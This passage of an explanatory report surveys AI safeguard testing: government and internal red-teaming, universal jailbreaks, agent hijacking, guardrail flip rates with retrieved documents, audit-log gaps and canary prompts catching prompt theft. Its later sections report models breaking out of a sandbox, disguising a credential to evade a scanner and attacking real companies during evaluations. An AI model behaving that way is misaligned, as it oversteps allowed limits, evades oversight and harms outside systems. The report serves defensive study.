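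One of OpenAI's own experiments shows how much a black-box tester can miss. Before releasing GPT-5.6, the company used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for *universal jailbreaks*, which are attacks that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With the filters' blocking switched off, the attack succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the model's 83.6% without any jailbreak. With blocking on, it succeeded on 10.0%, and after OpenAI improved the safeguards, it succeeded on none. A black-box tester with the same attack would have seen only the 10.0% and might have thought the model itself was resisting, when most of the resistance came from the filters.

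The division of work between layers can also change from one version to the next. In tests of the models' own resistance to known jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 59% of the attacks involving cybersecurity and 5.8% of those involving high-risk biology. OpenAI reports 91.5% and 97.3% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Someone using the two finished products would presumably have met refusals in both and could not have seen that the newer model itself was blocking attacks that the filters used to block.

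### What the companies opened up

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the American standards agency. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which describe each company's voluntary work with both bodies.

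| Kind of access | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to both institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Several early versions of its classifiers |
| Models with protections removed | Variants without certain guardrails | A range from no protection to full safeguards |
| Documents and design details | Internal guidance on biological misuse, details of safeguard design | Safeguard architecture, known vulnerabilities, safeguards reports, detailed content policy |
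| Live view of the filters | The written reasoning of its monitor models | Classifier scores |
| Special arrangements | Some safeguards and account bans switched off, custom configurations | Several configurations for comparison |
| Contact | Meetings about once a week | Daily contact at critical times |

Most of this is grey-box and outside-the-box access. Neither company lists its models' weights among what it shared. OpenAI gave CAISI narrower access than it gave UK AISI. CAISI received an early version of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and browses websites for its user, and later tested the released version.

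The institutes have confirmed the outline of the companies' accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mentions "non-public tooling and safeguard details" and refers readers to the companies for more. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same. Almost every detail therefore comes from the companies whose products were tested. The institutes would probably have objected to a false account, but neither notice lists the flaws, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies left any out.

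### Two harmless-looking flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. They were ordinary software flaws, and CAISI first thought that other protections would stop attackers from using them. The team later bypassed those protections by combining the flaws with *agent hijacking*, a form of indirect prompt injection in which planted text takes control of what an agent does. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged in to.

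A security engineer looking only at the software might reasonably have given the two flaws a low priority, and an AI red team looking only at prompts would not have found them. CAISI's team included people from both fields and also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help search for flaws.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, while Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak. The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI because it was already working with CAISI.

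### Flaws in the filters

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Between May and August 2025, it attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tested them again. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, some to correct how its software enforced policy, and some to retrain classifiers. OpenAI does not say how many reports led to each kind of fix, rank the flaws by severity, or say how long repairs took.

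One group of flaws lay in the product's configuration, which could let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. Training the classifiers better would not have helped, because the material never reached them. UK AISI found these flaws by testing the product end to end, an approach OpenAI calls "especially beneficial".

Anthropic gives five examples of what the two institutes found in its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but doesn't say how many flaws they found in total or how long repairs took. The testers misled early classifiers with injected text, disguised harmful requests in two broad ways, and built software that improved its own attacks. They also found a universal jailbreak that exposed a weakness in the design of the safeguards, which led Anthropic to restructure them instead of patching that one attack. When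 it published its account, Anthropic had patched the injection flaws but was still using a jailbreak from the automated software to improve its defences.

### Which findings needed the extra access

CAISI's discovery probably did not depend on special access. The early version helped the team understand how the parts of ChatGPT Agent fitted together, but they attacked the released product, which any paying customer could study. A skilled outsider with enough time might have made the same discovery, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak.

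The configuration flaws are a harder case. An ordinary user could have sent material through one of the gaps without knowing it. A user who received a forbidden answer would have known that moderation had failed, but not whether a filter had checked the answer and approved it or had never received it. These two faults need different repairs. Access to the monitor's reasoning would help to tell them apart, because a monitor that never ran would have produced no reasoning.

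Special access helped the testers a great deal in finding universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's filters. OpenAI had switched off account bans for them and let them read the monitor's reasoning, and it believes that malicious users without these advantages would find some of the same failures much harder to reach. Towards the end of the work, developing an attack that got past every filter triggered many warnings, and OpenAI argues that a real attacker would have lost the account by then. This is a fair argument for layered moderation, though it depends on the account checks linking all of an attacker's attempts to one person. An honest outside tester without a special arrangement would probably have lost the account too.

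Anthropic's testers could not have found flaws that existed only in unreleased prototype classifiers without being given access to those classifiers. Anthropic does not link its five examples to particular kinds of access. It reports that live classifier scores let testers refine their attacks. This is plausible because testers could learn from a hypothetical drop in score from 0.9 to 0.6 even if the filter blocked both attempts.

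Neither company describes comparing a team that had the extra access with an equally skilled team that did not. Both believe from experience that openness helped, but both also had reasons to present the partnership as a success. A trial that gave two such teams the same system and a fixed number of hours would show how much the access helps.

### Later rounds

The institutes kept finding flaws, though this took longer on some systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. The institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

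In 2026, UK AISI's published safeguard work with OpenAI shifted from biology to cybersecurity. The system card OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 in April reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check the final result because the version it received had a configuration problem. Outsiders therefore had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked.

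When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6, it could read the safety reasoner's thinking and the exact wording of the policy, and see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and these appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. By the launch in July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and counter the attacks that UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. Four private testing firms had comparable access for over a month and also found problems, all of which OpenAI dealt with before launch.

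The testers needed only hours, but they had help that attackers lack and had practised on earlier versions. The figure measures how quickly informed experts can find a flaw. Reading it as the time a criminal would need would overstate the danger.

The safeguards section of the GPT-6 Astra system card mentions no round of government testing. It reports that four private firms tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to get past the policy without spoiling the model's work. The firms received feedback on what different stages of the safeguards had blocked. OpenAI's internal testers, many of whom could also read the model's reasoning and the internal policies, did find new jailbreaks, which the company then countered. This is some evidence that testers with deeper access find more jailbreaks. But the internal team may also have had more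 time and computing power, and OpenAI does not report whether the jailbreaks it found would have met the criteria it set for the firms.

In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the British institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic had recently paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations after an incident at the institute in which the earlier Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real software project. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The incident may explain why the institute did not receive the new model, but eWeek treats the reason as an open question. The 2025 arrangements were voluntary, and a company can withdraw from such an arrangement or narrow it for any model.

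### Filters that also read retrieved documents

Researchers can study filters without any company's cooperation by using ones that anybody can download. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (October 2025), She, Peterson and colleagues examined what happens when a filter reads retrieved documents along with the user's request. They tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models instructed to act as filters.

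The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests. Each filter judged every request once by itself and once with five passages from Wikipedia that search software had picked as relevant. They did the same for output filters, using 54,179 answers from eight models. The passages were harmless and did not change what the user was asking for, so a reliable filter should have reached the same verdict both times. The measure was the flip rate:

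flip rate = verdicts that changed ÷ all verdicts compared

On average, the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on requests and 8.4% of verdicts on answers. The rate for requests ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the filter. In 72% of the changed verdicts on requests, the filter correctly flagged a harmful request without the passages but let it through with them. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing 24% of its verdicts on requests. About 90% of those changes were in the wrong direction, so it missed roughly 22 of every 100 harmful requests that it would have caught without the passages. For answers, the researchers checked 150 changed verdicts by hand and judged 64% of the changes to be for the worse.

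The passages seem to have made the filters more lenient in general. The researchers also tried 1,569 harmless requests, chosen because filters tend to block them by mistake. The filters' verdicts changed on about 14% of them, mostly from wrong to right. A company that measured only complaints about wrongly blocked requests might therefore conclude that adding documents had improved its filter.

A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect. Passages chosen at random also changed verdicts, as did passages from a different search method, though at a lower rate for most filters. Two simple remedies made little difference. Letting the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer cut its flip rate by about half a percentage point on requests and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the filters to ignore retrieved material reduced flips in most cases, but for four of the five input filters, a larger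 share of the remaining flips went in the wrong direction.

The experiment did not test the filters of any commercial product. OpenAI describes its safety reasoner as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which is related to the models in the experiment, but has given it special training and added other checks around it. The 10.9% should therefore not be read as the error rate of ChatGPT's moderation. The result does show that a filter's score on plain requests may not apply once the product adds documents.

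Hiding the documents from the filter would avoid this problem, but the filter then couldn't detect instructions planted in an email. A designer could run two filters, one for the request and one for the documents, but this would be slower. A black-box tester usually doesn't know which of these designs a product uses, and so doesn't know which weakness to look for.

### Why companies hide the details, and what it costs

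OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report because, it says, the full version contains details unsuitable for the public, "such as information potentially useful to attackers". UK AISI's results support this reason. If policy wording and live filter labels help government experts find a universal jailbreak within hours, they would also help criminals.

The argument against secrecy is that it delays repair, because honest testers must spend time working out what the safeguards are before they can find what is wrong with them. Anthropic's experience also supports this. It found that documents and policy details let the government teams concentrate on the most valuable areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses".

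Both arguments depend on the fact that information about a filter speeds up anyone attacking it. Publishing everything would help both attackers and testers, while sharing details privately with a few trusted teams helps mainly the testers. That makes private sharing the better policy for live filter scores and exact policy wording, at least while the filter is in use. Its weakness is that the company chooses the teams, so other researchers still have to look for flaws without this information.

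The argument for secrecy is much weaker for information about repairs. A company could publish the date of each report, the layer that failed and the date of the fix without helping anyone attack the current system. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating for the severity of jailbreaks and runs a response team around the clock, so it presumably has most of this information already. In the September 2025 accounts, the only repair time either company published was one business day, for the two flaws CAISI found.

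## Logging: missing audit records and leaked prompts

A log would have made several disputes in the earlier cases easier to settle. Anthropic's records could show which model wrote the text in Pliny the Liberator's screenshots, and a saved copy of the full text Grok received on 8 July 2025 would have immediately revealed the old instructions. Logging is the part of a deployed system that keeps such records. It can fail by leaving out something it should have recorded or by keeping something that a stranger later reads, and the model's reply looks normal in both cases.

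### What a system records, and who can read it

A log can record every step between the user's request and the answer, and the details that help an investigator are often ones a thief would want too.

| Record | What an investigator can learn | What a thief could find |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | What the user asked and received | Passwords, personal details, business plans |
| Retrieved files and pages | Whether planted text reached the model | Names or contents of confidential documents |
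| Tool calls | What the assistant did, and with which inputs | Customer data, access keys |
| Filter decisions | Which layer blocked a request or let it through | Hints about where a filter is weak |
| Model and prompt versions | Whether the system had changed since its last test | Usually little |

Log records are usually spread among several companies. A customer's administrators can search an audit log, the product's maker holds more detailed records, and the company that runs the model may keep its own copy of each prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that AI providers have no standard procedure for handing evidence to an outside investigator, who therefore depends on their cooperation.

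Much of the evidence also disappears quickly. Few systems save the full text that the software assembles for the model, so it is usually lost once the model finishes the request. Document stores change from day to day, and a provider may update its model without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first, and to copy the document store and record the software versions before trying to reproduce the fault.

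In the example of an assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product, the advice firm could use its logs to find the documents the assistant retrieved before each bad recommendation. It could then replay the requests with and without a suspicious document. It would have to run each version many times, because the same model can answer the same question differently. If the bad advice appeared only when the document was present, the document would be the likely cause. But if the log omitted that document, the firm might never think to test it.

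### Files that Copilot read without a record

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes used a file in an answer without leaving a record in the customer's audit log. He reported the gap to Microsoft the same day. Microsoft rated it "important", the second-highest of its four grades, and completed a fix on 17 August. Korman then published an account titled *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025). The gap could occur by accident, as it did for Korman, but an employee could also cause it on purpose. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described it publicly in August 2024, about a year before the fix.

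Copilot's replies did not reveal the problem, because the answers were correct and the employee was allowed to read the files. Korman could find it because a customer can check the log against what Copilot has just done. This is a modest form of grey-box access, and many of Microsoft's customers had it.

Companies use audit logs to clear people as well as to accuse them, so an incomplete log can be worse than its error rate suggests. In an invented example, an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a departing employee used Copilot to read a secret file, but finds no log entry for it. If the log records every access, the missing entry clears the employee. If the log misses 20% of accesses, the chance that the employee read the file is 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the employee knew how to prevent the entry, the chance is still 50%.

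Microsoft told Korman that it would not assign the flaw a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and did not plan to notify customers. It explained that the fix reached Copilot automatically, so customers had nothing to do. Korman objected that Microsoft had promised in 2024 to publish vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. Microsoft answered that the promise covered only flaws it rated "critical". EchoLeak was rated critical and received a number, although customers had nothing to install in that case either.

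Microsoft applied its policy consistently, but the policy suits this flaw badly. Most flaws stop doing harm once the company repairs the software, whereas the entries missing from before August 2025 are still missing. Customers also needed to act, by reconsidering any investigation, court case or compliance report that had relied on the log. They could not do this without being told about the flaw, and they cannot tell from the log how many entries are missing.

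### Decoys in two million prompts

A customer can check its own log for missing entries, but it cannot check who reads the copies of its prompts held by other companies. Many AI products send prompts to an *inference provider*, a company that runs models on its own computers for other businesses. Some customers reach these providers through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many providers. The product's users may not know which companies receive their prompts. In *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, Ofonagoro (2026) reported a breach at one provider that exposed material including conversations with the assistant in Notion, a popular note-taking product.

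Customers can often choose *Zero Data Retention*, a setting under which the provider should not routinely store prompts or replies after processing them. The setting does not visibly change the replies, so an ordinary test cannot show whether the provider follows it.

The security company Dragos found a way to test from outside whether prompts leak. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, its chief research officer, HD Moore, described sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained unique web addresses and *canary credentials*, which are decoy passwords or keys that set off an alarm when someone tries them. According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the main control was that each secret went into one prompt, to one provider, and could be used only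 on systems Moore's team controlled. The keys for Amazon's cloud service were genuine but opened only empty accounts. If somebody used one, the team could look up the prompt it came from, along with the model, the route and the privacy setting.

The prompts led Dragos to three providers whose data attackers were stealing. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July, and the largest involved a couple of hundred Amazon keys that Dragos had sent to one provider in a few short periods in late October. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the thief took every request sent in those periods, tried some keys within hours and later made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems. One attacker appears to have broken into two of the providers, since someone used secrets from both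 on a single rented server. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the providers also handled real customers' requests, which the attackers almost certainly copied too.

Some sellers on a marketplace for cheap access to models read their customers' prompts without breaking in, by switching on request logging. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in to a server with full administrator rights, typing each attempt by hand. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German commentary on the report, remarks that hardly any of this involved a sophisticated attack.

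Moore's team also found that a Chinese AI lab, which it did not name, had opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked Zero Data Retention or "no data collection". Those settings evidently did not protect the prompts, though the higher share may only reflect the routes those requests took. Prompts sent to American companies that host the lab's models led to the same visits.

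Dragos sells threat detection, incident response and red-team services, so it gains from the report's advice that companies need canaries. But companies with the opposite interest support the report's central findings. OpenRouter removed providers after its own investigation, and Together AI, an inference provider, confirmed that a thief had taken some of the decoys.

### How the companies replied

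OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) appeared three days after the report. OpenRouter said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It notified customers who might be affected and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, in some cases as a precaution (an endpoint is one provider's access point for a particular model). It also removed three providers, which it did not name. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether these are the three providers that Dragos found to be breached. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously.

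Together AI's *Security event* is one of three provider notices that OpenRouter links to, along with those of Novita and Phala. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the company had, for software testing, saved samples of customers' requests to three models in a private online repository, mostly on four days in June and July. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in public code, and an outsider used it to download the samples, which included five of the researchers' decoys. The models' replies to customers would have been the same whether or not Together AI had kept copies of their prompts.

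*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports the explanation that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, published on 24 November. MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and opened some of them automatically. Some of the affected requests were marked Zero Data Retention. MiniMax has turned this off on the routes it has confirmed, and it found no sign, in the requests it checked, that anyone else had received the prompts or replies. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, was more cautious and told customers who had used three of the models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

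MiniMax's account resembles what Dragos observed at the unnamed lab, but the resemblance does not prove that MiniMax is that lab. The account is also consistent with an innocent motive, since security software often opens links to check whether they are dangerous. A customer who had asked for no data collection would still have reason to complain.

### What a decoy can and cannot locate

Moore's results weaken the claim that outsiders cannot see failures in scaffolding. Without access to any provider's logs, the team discovered thefts that the providers had missed. As with EchoLeak, the researchers succeeded by looking outside the chat window. The evidence appeared in Amazon's records and on Dragos's servers, sometimes weeks after the model had replied.

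A decoy shows that somebody read a prompt, but the prompt may have passed through several companies on the way to the model. Dragos tried to map these routes and traced about 2,000, several hundred of which included a system it could not identify. One router was forwarding some requests to the marketplace, and no customer had been told. Its operator later told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

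Even when the provider is known, it may be unclear where inside it the leak occurred. Some of the keys in the largest theft came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, though KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation of the pattern, not a confirmed cause. If Dragos is right, a retention setting could not have helped, because the attacker had the text before the provider could delete it. But many systems also log rejected requests, so a thief who stole a log that included them might have held the same keys. The provider needs to know which happened, since the first calls for securing its network entrance and the second for securing or shrinking its logs.

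An episode at the Chinese lab also has more than one possible explanation. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a certain prompt, someone posted the secret web address it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the address. The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. That person may have been an employee looking into Dragos's complaint, and a log containing only web addresses, like the one MiniMax describes, would also have been enough to find the rest of the link. The episode proves that somebody had kept the address, which a customer who chose Zero Data Retention would not expect, but it does not prove that they had kept the whole prompt.

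An absence of alarms is even weaker evidence, because a decoy works only if the thief tries it. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief tries 1% of the keys they steal. The chance that at least one of *n* stolen decoys raises an alarm is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 87% with 200 decoys, but only about 5% with five, the number in Together AI's leak. A thief who wanted business plans and ignored the keys would never set off an alarm. Dragos's three breaches are therefore a minimum, and a provider that passed the test may still have been robbed by someone with other interests.

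### Keeping logs and deleting them

To find out whose requests the attackers had taken, the three breached providers needed logs that were detailed and went back far enough. The earliest theft began in mid-July, and Dragos's report appeared four months later. A provider that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no July logs by early September.

Keeping records for longer makes the next theft worse, though. In an incident at another company that month, an intruder retrieved chat histories and logs from 18 agents, and the logs exposed two customers' access keys (NEAR AI, 2026). Deleting the records would have reduced that harm, but the intruder could also have watched requests as one of the servers processed them, including requests in NEAR AI's confidential mode.

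Laws also differ on what providers should keep. The European Union's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. China's rules for public generative AI services forbid providers from keeping identifiable records of what users typed without a lawful reason. To comply with both, a provider would have to decide in advance which records an investigation is likely to need.

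One compromise is for the customer to keep the full record while the provider keeps only an outline, such as the time, the model version, the route and the filters' decisions. The provider could add a *hash* of each prompt, a short code computed from the text, so that a customer who still had the prompt could prove that the provider had handled it. Anyone who stole the hashes could still recover very short prompts by guessing. The outline would be enough to notify customers affected by a breach, but it would be much less useful for catching misuse, because the account checks that OpenAI's system cards describe depend on reading what people wrote.

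Another approach is to delete quickly but stop as soon as someone reports an incident. That protects most customers most of the time, but it fails when the report comes months late, as it did here. It also requires a company to keep the data its customers are angry about. MiniMax instead deleted the web addresses from its security logs after the complaint. Customers had good reason to want them gone, but those entries were also the best evidence of how many prompts the monitoring had affected. Unless MiniMax kept a copy for investigators, nobody outside the company can now check its account against them.

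## What internal red teams and outside researchers have each found

Outsiders found most of the flaws described so far. Companies also test their own products, with access that outsiders lack. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published some of their findings.

### More than 100 products at Microsoft

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Some were standalone models, and others were finished systems such as copilots and plugins. The team looks for flaws and leaves repairs to the staff responsible for each product.

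The report draws eight lessons. Testers should start from the harm a product could do, which depends on its use: the same model is more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps write fiction. Testers seldom need mathematical attacks that require access to a model's internals, because simple methods often work as well, especially when testers combine weaknesses in several parts of a product. Language models make old security problems worse and add new ones. Benchmarks cannot replace red-teaming, since they measure only harms that somebody has already defined. Automation lets a team test more, but people still have to choose what to test and judge the results in fields such as medicine. Harms such as bias are common and hard to measure. Finally, the work never ends, so the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth.

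Four of the five case studies concern how a model behaves, for example how a chatbot answers people in distress. The fifth concerns a flaw outside the model. An application that processed video used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video program, and a malicious file could make the service contact parts of the internal network it should not have reached. Microsoft's product staff updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. Testing the model would not have revealed the flaw, though an outsider who could upload videos might have found it. Ananto and colleagues found the same kind of flaw, server-side request forgery, in connectors.

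The report also mentions an operation that took private user data by combining prompt injections with a product's ability to run code. In another of its examples, outside researchers showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The weakness was in how the services transmitted the text, so retraining the models would not have fixed it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues published their report in January 2025, the month Aim Labs found EchoLeak. They explain their method with an imagined copilot that summarises email and a scammer who sends it hidden instructions. Microsoft's red team therefore knew this kind of attack well, and had used it to extract private data in several operations. The report does not show whether the team had tried it on Microsoft 365 Copilot. If it had, it either missed the chain that Aim Labs found or did not get it fixed.

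### GPT-Red, an automated attacker

OpenAI has automated much of the search for prompt injections. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker model that the company trained by having it compete with defender models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defender fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training used about as much computing power as the same stage of training for OpenAI's recent products.

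Each exercise starts with an ordinary task, such as making slides from market reports. OpenAI's software picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant something, and GPT-Red creates the text or image that goes there. It can try a draft on the defender, study the result and revise. The exercises cover web pages, emails, calendar entries, the output of other tools, files in programming projects, screenshots and some attacks typed directly into a chat. GPT-Red cannot change the search tool itself or the user's protected files. It often sees the probabilities the defender assigned to its words, which is grey-box access in Casper and colleagues' sense.

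GPT-Red found working attacks on every model in the GPT-5 series before GPT-5.6. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded far more often on scenarios from a public competition than the human entrants had. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a similar exercise, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, and none of the competition's human-written attacks worked when OpenAI replayed them. Resistance to one difficult family of attacks rose from 5.2% with GPT-5.1 to 95.9% with GPT-5.6. The gains were smaller on some tasks and attacks that OpenAI had kept out of the training, where GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks.

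These results mostly describe how the model responds to text that the scaffolding delivers, so many faults in the scaffolding itself would not show up in them. The exercise specifies where GPT-Red should put its attack, whereas Aim Labs had to discover that a stranger's email could reach Copilot's answers and that the data could then get out. The exercise also would not reveal a filter that never ran or an audit log with missing entries. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of scenarios and kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses, and that leaving out the product's other safeguards makes attacks look more successful than they would be in practice.

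In one test, GPT-Red attacked a complete working system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent that customers message on Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The agent had accepted a false sign that a message came from an administrator. Software that checked the sender's account before changing a price would probably have prevented this, even if the model was fooled.

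### What OpenAI learned by using a model

Some failures appeared only when OpenAI's staff used a model for work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is about an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

In one case, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to keep its programs from reaching outside systems, should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour finding a flaw in it and then posted the results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already seen the work and used it in their own entries.

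Earlier models had given up at the same point. A sandbox that has passed every test can therefore fail with a more persistent model, even if nobody has changed it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. It openly described doing this in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI's controls checked each action separately and missed what the whole sequence was leading to.

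OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to follow its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity, but that understates some of them, such as an attempt, without good reason, to get into computing resources belonging to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the first several weeks, but it published no figures for how often the failures occurred before or after the changes.

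An outsider could have seen the post on GitHub but not the broken sandbox behind it. OpenAI found the failures because it was monitoring the model's use and had limited the number of users.

### Tests that reached real companies

The day after that report, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and disclosed a fourth incident in September.

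All four began with the same configuration error. Anthropic was measuring its models' hacking skill with exercises built by a partner, Irregular, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, and it set no limits on where the model could look. The machines were in fact connected to the internet, but because of a misunderstanding neither company knew this. Checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, could have exposed the mistake. Anthropic had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

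The error explains how the models reached real systems. What they did there varied.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, an early version | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target | Identified the company as real in its reasoning and continued |
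| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the models (a harness is the software that runs a model). By September, it instead attributed the models' conduct to biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that their targets were real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It also regretted inferring the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

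Experiments supported the new diagnosis. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns.

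Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had intentionally given it internet access. A correct configuration would have prevented the four incidents at Anthropic, but the models' tendencies would have remained, and another test or product could have exposed them.

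Anthropic had seen no warning of behaviour this severe in its ordinary pre-release testing, which had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, along with live monitoring and stricter requirements for its testing partners. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

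Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing logs from 141,006 test runs. The incidents involved six of those runs, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The review missed a set of transcripts from machines with internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

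Neither of the two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion. The public registry where Mythos 5 published its package removed it automatically after about an hour, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its operators knew where the package came from. Reading the logs is not always enough to catch an incident either. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true.

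### A competition with 464 entrants

Outsiders have no such logs, but many people can attack the same models at once. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a three-week public competition in late 2025 with AI companies and the British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), drew 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

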